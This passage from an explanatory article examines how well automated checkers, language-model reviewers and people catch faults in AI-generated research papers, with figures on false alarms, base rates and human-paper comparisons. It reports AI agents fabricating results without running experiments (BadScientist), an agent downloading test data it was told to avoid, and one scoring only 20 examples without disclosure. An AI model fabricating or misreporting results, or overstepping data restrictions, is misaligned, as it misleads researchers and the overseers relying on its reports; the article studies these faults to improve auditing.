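The journal version of *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, published in *PNAS* in October 2026, adds a fifth fault, replacing or altering the dataset without disclosing it. It reports 53.7% accuracy from the paper alone and 81.5% with logs and code. The main text doesn't state the overall shares of faults caught and false alarms, but it gives an F1 score, which combines the share of faults caught with the share of flags that are right. If half the projects were faulty, the accuracy and F1 score imply that the checker with logs and code caught about 79% of faults and flagged about 16% of clean projects.

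That looks like an improvement on the preprint, but the mix of faults had also changed and the test set seems to have been smaller. Luo and colleagues also warn that their checker is not a general-purpose auditor, because it looks for specific faults using rules they wrote for each one. None of those rules covers the main fault reported in Google's audit, where a paper describes a different algorithm from the one in its code.

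Reviewers that see only the manuscript can do much worse when someone tries to fool them. Liu and colleagues cite *BadScientist*, by Jiang and colleagues, in which agents wrote up fabricated results without running any experiments. Reviewers based on language models accepted up to 82% of these papers. Some reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still scored the paper high enough for acceptance.

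### How often a flag is right

The share of flagged papers that are faulty depends on how common faults are. At the preprint's overall rates, the checker flags 78.3% of faulty papers and 30% of clean ones. If 30 of 100 papers were faulty, it would flag an average of 23.5 faulty papers and 21 clean ones, so only 53% of the flagged papers would be faulty.

In general, if a share *π* of papers is faulty, and the checker catches a share *c* of the faulty ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean ones, the share of flags that are right is

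*πc* / (*πc* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The result changes a great deal with *π*:

| Faulty papers in 100 | Faulty papers flagged | Clean papers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged papers that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 | 27 | 22% | 3% |
| 30 | 23.5 | 21 | 53% | 12% |
| 60 | 47.0 | 12 | 80% | 32% |

With the rates implied by the *PNAS* version, about 68% of flags would be correct if 30% of papers were faulty, and just over a third would be correct if 10% were. So a flag from a checker like this justifies inspecting the code but is weak grounds for rejecting a paper.

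Running several checks makes false alarms more likely, because a clean paper has to pass all of them to avoid a flag. If the checker's mistakes were independent across the preprint's four checks, about 77% of clean papers would get at least one false flag. The real figure might be lower, since one model may tend to make its mistakes on the same papers.

False alarms also distort any fault rate that comes from an automated audit. In the example with 30 faulty papers, the checker flags 44.5, so anyone who reported the flags as faults would overstate the rate by half. If the checker's error rates are known, the true share can be recovered as

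(flagged share − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Meng and colleagues didn't publish error rates for the judges behind their 43%, so nobody can correct that figure in this way.

### More readings, more false alarms

Dong, an independent researcher, measured how well a language model finds errors when it reads code repeatedly. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote two short Python functions for each of 540 programming problems. Each problem had some tests that were visible to Haiku and others that were hidden. Dong kept the 110 functions that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. These resemble silent errors because the code runs and passes all the visible tests.

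The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, caught 10.7% of these functions in a single reading. Over eight readings, it flagged 30.0% of them at least once, along with 16.0% of a sample of correct functions. When Dong pooled 20 readings from three groups of models, the models caught 48.2% but also flagged 36.0% of the correct functions.

Many of the missed errors may have been impossible to find. The three groups of models completely missed 57 of the 110 functions. Two models examined these misses and judged that in 44 of them, the problem's wording didn't settle the right answer. No person checked those judgements, and one of the two models was the agent that ran Dong's studies. Research code can have the same problem. If a paper doesn't specify how to treat missing data, an auditor may have no basis for calling the code wrong.

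Dong also tested the reasoning behind the tool's rule that the writer and auditor models must come from different companies. Over eight readings, a stronger Claude model, from the same company as the writer, caught 26 percentage points fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Terra. It also flagged only 3.3% of correct functions, so it may simply have been less likely to flag any function. When Dong counted every criticism, including those graded as minor, Claude caught 59.1% of the faulty functions and GPT-5.6 Terra caught 34.5%, but Claude also criticised more of the correct ones. Dong concludes that the comparison doesn't measure auditing ability.

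Results on scientific code were equally sensitive to the set-up. Dong used SciCode, which breaks research problems into steps and has tests written by scientists. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs and 68.7% of the correct ones over eight readings. Some of its objections were that a program for one step didn't solve the entire problem. When Dong rewrote the instructions around the step, the auditor flagged 72.8% of the faulty programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. The programs were the same both times, so an auditor's error rates in one study may not hold in another that words the task differently.

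Other tests have also found high false-alarm rates. Dong cites Chelate and Heuer, whose language-model reviewers nearly always found planted flaws in statistical work but also flagged 17% to 50% of correct scripts.

### When the log and the paper agree on a wrong number

An automated checker can trace a report's numbers to their source files without using a language model. Dong tested such a checker on 74 small research results, each in a clean version and a version with a planted fault.

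In 49 of the faulty versions, the report, the results file and the log did not all match. The tracing check flagged all 49 and none of the clean versions. In the other 25, Dong had written the same wrong number in all three, and the check flagged none of them.

The check tests whether the records agree with one another, so it can't catch an error they all share. Suppose the crop-disease program really scored 81, but the log, the results file and the paper all give 84. The check finds the paper's 84 in both the results file and the log, and passes the paper.

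A language model did much better on these 25 cases. It flagged 23, usually because it had worked out the answer from the code. In one case the report gave a value of 1,000, and the model calculated that it should be 1. For two of the 23, though, its calculation was wrong, so it reached the right verdict by luck.

This method works only for results small enough to calculate while reading. No model can work out a neural network's test accuracy by looking at the training code. Re-running the program would expose the false 84, because the program in this example is correct. If the computation itself is wrong, a re-run only repeats the error, so someone would have to find the mistake or write a correct version to compare it with.

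The language model also flagged 12 of the 74 supposedly clean versions. Dong read all 12 objections and found that eight were correct, because Dong had made mistakes in building those examples. The other four were false alarms. Other studies may have the same problem, so a checker's published false-alarm rate can be too high if nobody has read its objections.

In a similar test on tables of scientific data, a program with rules taken from the data's documentation caught 92 of 140 planted faults, and the language model caught 65. Together they caught 112, because they often caught different faults. The language model found none of the 20 tables in which Dong had shuffled the column of answers, so that each row had another row's result. Missing this fault is serious for an AI scientist system, because a program trained on such a table would run normally.

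### Eight people and 36 planted errors

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do better with an AI assistant that can search a project's records. The system, also called DiscoveryAgent, saves its reasoning, code and results at every step. An audit agent, a language model with access to those records, answers questions about them.

The developers took a research run on predicting the effects of protein mutations and had audit agents write it up as a paper. Language models suggested 75 ways to misrepresent the results. The developers removed duplicates and errors that were too easy or nearly impossible to find, then had a language model insert the remaining 36 in the paper.

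Eight participants then had an hour each to find errors. Four, chosen at random, had the paper and the code. They could search the code for keywords but could not use AI tools. The other four also had the saved records and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code only | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
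| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four participants without AI found only one planted error in total. This is discouraging for conferences that hope volunteer reviewers will notice such errors if they are given the code. But participants with an audit agent also found fewer than four of the 36 errors on average. A reported error that matched no planted one may still have been real, since an AI-written paper can contain other errors.

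Each group had four people, so a single talented reviewer could change the averages a lot. Even if everyone in one group had beaten everyone in the other, such a split would happen by chance about once in 35 times. All eight reviewers also worked on the same paper, and the audit agents' developers designed and ran the test.

The comparison also changed two things at once, since one group had both an AI assistant and the saved records and the other had neither. An ordinary coding agent with the same repository might have done as well as the audit agent, and most reviewers today could use one. All the errors were in the paper, so the experiment doesn't show whether either group would have found a bug in the code.

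A person is still useful for checking an audit agent's claims. In one exchange, an agent reported a statistical error, then withdrew the claim after the participant pointed to a figure that seemed to contradict it.

### What each record can expose

These experiments mostly gave a checker all the records or almost none, so they can't say how much each kind contributes. In principle, they expose different faults:

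| Record | What it can expose | What it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Code | False descriptions, wrong formulas, leaked or replaced data | Which version produced the reported score |
| Logs | Invented numbers, scores from other runs, where the data came from | A wrong computation that finished normally |
| Random seeds | A score that an exact re-run does not reproduce | Whether someone chose a lucky seed |
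| Discarded runs | Post-hoc selection | Whether the winning program is correct |

Queen and colleagues describe an error that reading the code can catch. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. Its program grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes whose names began with "CD" as one family, though many of them are unrelated. The program ran, but the mistake undermined that round's conclusion. A later audit found the mistake.

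The logs were more useful in the protein project. DiscoveryAgent had used saved predictions that an audit agent traced to a download of the test data, which the system had been told to avoid. A reader of the code might have seen only that it loaded a file. Because the log showed the round of the download, the developers could go back to an earlier state, tighten the restrictions and continue from there.

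A random seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, such as which photographs go into the test data. With the same seed, software and hardware, a re-run should give nearly the same score. Without the seed, a checker has to allow for chance variation, so it may accept a paper that reports 84 for a program that scores 82.

Discarded runs are the best evidence of post-hoc selection. If a system tried 40 versions, the 39 losing scores show how much luck may have contributed to the winning one.

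Logs also have to be organised well enough to search. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on classifying stars, falsified half of them, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones. The model's average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 with the report alone. It did worse on reports from two competing systems, even with their records. In one case, the developers had deleted a warning that the system had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

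Even complete logs can be falsified. Luo and colleagues created some of their test cases by editing logs, and an author who wanted to hide a fault could do the same. A public archive that records each step as it happens, like the one FARS used, makes such editing harder.

### What developers release and what journals require

Most systems do not come with the records needed for these checks. The survey by Ding and colleagues counted a system towards the 38% if it had either random seeds or execution traces, so the share with full logs may be lower. The 83% is the share of systems that released code, but a system's own source code isn't the same as the experiment code behind each of its papers.

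In the *PNAS* version of *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, the researchers again call for journals and conferences to require logs and code, but they acknowledge that logs take up a lot of storage and that some systems are proprietary. They suggest using AI to read the logs, but false alarms would again be a problem unless people checked what the AI flagged.

As of October 2026, Luo and colleagues describe peer review as based mainly on the manuscript, with code as an occasional supplement, and they name no journal or conference that requires logs. Even at Agents4Science, which did audit code, 21 of the 48 accepted papers had no code available.

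## Do papers written by people have the same faults?

Google's auditors found that the method section did not match the code in 43% of the papers they checked, and the FARS volunteers flagged 27.9% of theirs. Both groups checked only AI-generated papers. People write bad research code too, so human papers might have failed the same checks just as often.

*FARS* nevertheless says that faults visible in the code "distinguish AI-generated papers from human-written ones". Its volunteers reviewed no human-written papers, so their audit can't support that comparison. The claim may still be true of some faults. People probably seldom invent a whole table by accident, but they can make a method section wrong just by changing the code late.

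### Coding errors in 110 published articles

One of the best figures for papers written by people comes from outside machine learning. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, had teams of researchers re-run and re-examine the analyses in 110 articles from leading journals. The teams found coding errors in about 25% of the articles, not counting minor problems such as missing packages.

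Many of these were silent errors, which re-running the code wouldn't have exposed. Some programs contained large numbers of duplicated observations or mislabelled the main treatment variable. Others used a different model or estimator from the one reported in the paper, which is a method-code mismatch.

The 25% isn't directly comparable with Google's 43%. The articles had passed peer review at journals that require authors to share their data and code, so they should contain fewer errors than ordinary research. The AI-generated papers had not been screened this way. But the 25% covers coding errors of every kind, while the 43% covers only false descriptions of the method. Brodeur and colleagues also think 25% is too low, because the teams may have missed errors and many authors had not shared their raw data or the code that cleaned it.

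The articles' authors could also respond to the criticism. About 95% of those contacted replied, and around two thirds of the teams said this improved their reports, often by clarifying what a variable meant. Agents4Science did not give authors this chance, and a system that runs unattended has no author to ask. The audits of AI-generated papers may therefore include some false alarms that an author would have cleared up.

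### Mismatches that somebody noticed

*SciCoQA* covers machine learning, where most AI scientist systems work. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected mismatches that people had already reported. Some came from GitHub, where researchers publish code and users can file an "issue" about a problem. A small language model went through 10,636 issues and picked out 232 that seemed to describe a mismatch, and 59 remained after a manual check. Others came from 171 reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a published paper. GPT-5 extracted 132 possible mismatches from these reports, of which 65 remained after checking. Two language models then compared each remaining mismatch with the paper and code, and a person settled any disagreements. This left 92 mismatches in 72 papers.

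Based on the published percentages, the code followed different logic from the text in about 51 of the 92. The text omitted an important component in about 29, and the code lacked a step that the text described in about 12. For example, one paper described a network that multiplies a signal by one learned number and adds another. The code limited both numbers to between 0 and 1, so the multiplication could shrink the signal but not amplify it.

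Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini did best of 22 language models, each finding 43 of the 92. Models had the most trouble with components that the paper's text leaves out. Any program contains many details that a paper needn't mention, so the model has to judge which omissions matter.

Human-written papers may also contain far more mismatches than people report. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the additional mismatches that three models claimed to have found in 20 of the papers. Together with those already known, the confirmed mismatches came to 129, or more than six per paper, compared with an average of 1.3 in the original collection.

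These figures don't give the share of human papers with a mismatch, since the collection includes only papers in which somebody had found one. The reproducibility reports allow a rough estimate, though. They supplied 50 of the 92 mismatches, and the GitHub issues can account for at most 42 of the 72 papers, so between 30 and 50 of the 171 reports (18% to 29%) contained a confirmed mismatch. The true share among those papers is probably higher, because not everyone who reproduces a paper compares its text with the code line by line. The share among human papers in general could be lower, because the researchers chose which papers to reproduce and may have preferred ones that looked doubtful.

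Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest some innocent causes, such as one person writing the paper and another writing the code. AutoResearchClaw similarly separates coding and writing into different stages.

### Why 1,149 of 12,686 is not an error rate

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, used GitHub issues on a much larger scale to test whether AI agents could predict the problems users report when reproducing a paper's work. They started with 12,686 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2024 and at ICLR in 2026. They kept the 1,149 papers that had at least one such report, which had 7,553 issues in total.

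The 9% figure depends heavily on which papers have public code that people try to use, so it doesn't show that 9% of machine-learning papers are faulty. It leaves out papers without a usable GitHub repository, whatever the quality of their code. At NeurIPS 2022, users had reported problems with 54% of the papers in the datasets and benchmarks track, compared with 9% in the main track. The most likely reason is that more people download a dataset than re-run an experiment, not that dataset creators are less careful.

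Code can also have faults that nobody has reported. Li and colleagues had an agent examine three repositories with no reported issues. It found 18 possible problems, and a manual check supported 14 of them.

Most of the complaints are also about problems other than method-code mismatches, such as a package that won't install or a missing file. The largest category, "silent wrong setup", makes up 52% to 59% of the issues in each conference track, but it includes missing model files and missing evaluation instructions as well as mismatches. Li and colleagues sorted 89 problems that an agent had ranked first but users hadn't reported, and only three were conflicts between the paper's procedure and the code's. The agent was looking for problems that users would be likely to report, so it may have passed over others.

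### When a result can't be reproduced

A failed attempt to reproduce a paper is even weaker evidence of a fault, because the mistake may lie in the attempt. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents on reproducing results from 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. Even with the released code, data and trained model, the best agent reproduced the chosen result for only 14 of 34 papers. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget, so the agents often stopped long before they had to.

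Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, tried to separate the possible causes. They gave an agent 20 published papers based on SEER, a US cancer registry, along with the data and manuals, and it wrote its own code. Of 2,190 individual claims, it reproduced 1,694, came close on 76 and failed on 420. The researchers used a language model to sort the failures by cause and reviewed its diagnoses against the saved evidence:

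| Cause | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data unavailable or since revised | 251 | 59.8% |
| Error by the agent | 48 | 11.4% |
| Paper doesn't fully specify the analysis | 47 | 11.2% |
| Original software unavailable, so the agent approximated it | 28 | 6.7% |
| Suspected error in extracting or grading the claim | 20 | 4.8% |
| Unresolved | 26 | 6.2% |

Each diagnosis needs different evidence. Missing detail is the cause if the paper and the manuals allow more than one analysis. The agent's error is the cause if its program departs from something the paper states clearly, as when it selected the wrong group of patients (13 claims). The data can be the cause even when the paper is clear and the program is right. For example, the registry removed Detroit from its standard releases in 2022, so researchers can no longer rebuild the exact patient groups used in some older studies.

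The table has no row for mistakes by a paper's own authors. To show that there was such a mistake, the researchers would have to run a clearly specified analysis correctly on the same data and get a different number. They would usually need the original code to find the mistake itself. Any such cases are probably among the 26 unresolved claims, although the researchers could have misdiagnosed some and put them in another row.

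In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), agents recreated the tables in 48 social-science papers from a description of the methods, without seeing the original code. Another agent then compared the new programs with the originals and most often traced the differences to the papers, which had described their own code incompletely or incorrectly. In one dataset, the number 200 stood for Democrats, but the paper didn't say so, and one agent guessed 100 while another guessed 200.

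Other researchers had already confirmed that all 48 papers were reproducible, so a gap in the description doesn't mean that the finding is wrong. The stated causes of the differences were also unreliable. People checked a sample and confirmed 49 of 53 differences as meaningful, but only 33 of 49 stated causes.

### What a fair comparison would need

People and AI systems would have to work on the same tasks, with the same data and starter code. Google's tasks might be suitable, since human experts have already solved at least some of them. Both sides would also have to submit every paper they finished, because people normally publish their better work, whereas Google's auditors kept the result of every run.

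The auditors would then apply the same checks to every paper without knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote it, because someone who expects an AI system to invent numbers may search its logs harder. Writing style and code comments can reveal the author, so an editor might first have to put all the submissions into one format. Planting a few known faults in both kinds of paper would show whether the auditors catch them equally often.

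Such a study would also have to be fairly large. If the true rates were 25% for people and 43% for AI systems, it would need about 110 papers of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Google's audit had 15 papers per system.

*TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which tests whether software can recognise invented tables of results, uses part of this design. It compares AI-fabricated papers with 1,012 recent human-written papers in the same field and format, because a detector might otherwise succeed just by noticing a different subject or outdated conventions. It does not test the code behind the tables.

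*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison of AI and human research. It applied nearly the same checklist to 20 projects by AI agents and 10 published by human researchers, all about the inner workings of neural networks. An AI agent and a human expert each examined every project and ran its code.

More than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check. At most two passed them all, so at least eight of the ten human projects failed at least one. Some of these checks cover fairly minor problems, such as missing packages. Seven of the 30 projects failed a more relevant check, on whether the code carried out the plan.

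People wrote at least one of those seven. Its authors reported testing how well their method resisted attacks, but the repository contained no code for the test. They may have run the test without releasing the code. In one of the AI projects, the agent calculated a score from only the first 20 examples without saying so. It reported 0.66, while the full dataset gave 0.72.

These rates combine both groups, so they can't show whether the AI agents did worse. The tasks also differed, because the human projects were original research while half of the AI projects repeated published work. Bai and colleagues don't mention hiding the projects' origin from the experts.

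### One fault in many papers

Even if people and AI systems had the same fault rate, the AI systems' faults might do more harm. A researcher who misunderstands a formula may make errors in a few papers, but an AI scientist system with a faulty component can repeat the mistake in every paper it writes. With FARS, a paper costs only about $1,120 to produce.

The audits contain small examples of this, such as the wrong reference that AutoResearchClaw repeated and the weakness it shares with SAGE. These are much smaller in scale than hundreds of papers with the same bug, so the argument is still mostly hypothetical.

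Shared faults would be especially harmful when someone combines the results of many studies. If 20 papers contain unrelated mistakes, some will raise the result and others will lower it, so the average may still be roughly right. But if all 20 use the same faulty program to load their data, they may all be wrong in the same direction. This can also happen with papers written by people, because people copy one another's code, but it probably happens more slowly.

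People would struggle to check papers as fast as AI systems can produce them. FARS finished a paper every two and a half hours on average. The experts in Bai and colleagues' study took 2.2 hours to check one project, and Brodeur and colleagues' teams spent an average of 13 working days on each article. At 13 days per paper, a single team working every day would need almost six years to check all 166 FARS papers.

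Automated checks are much cheaper. The best agent that Li and colleagues tested examined a paper and its repository for about $1.26, although it identified only a quarter of the users' complaints exactly. A fault that a system repeats may also be easier to fix, because the developers have to correct the system only once, for example by adding a repair step like ScientistTwo's. Papers already in circulation would still have to be corrected separately.
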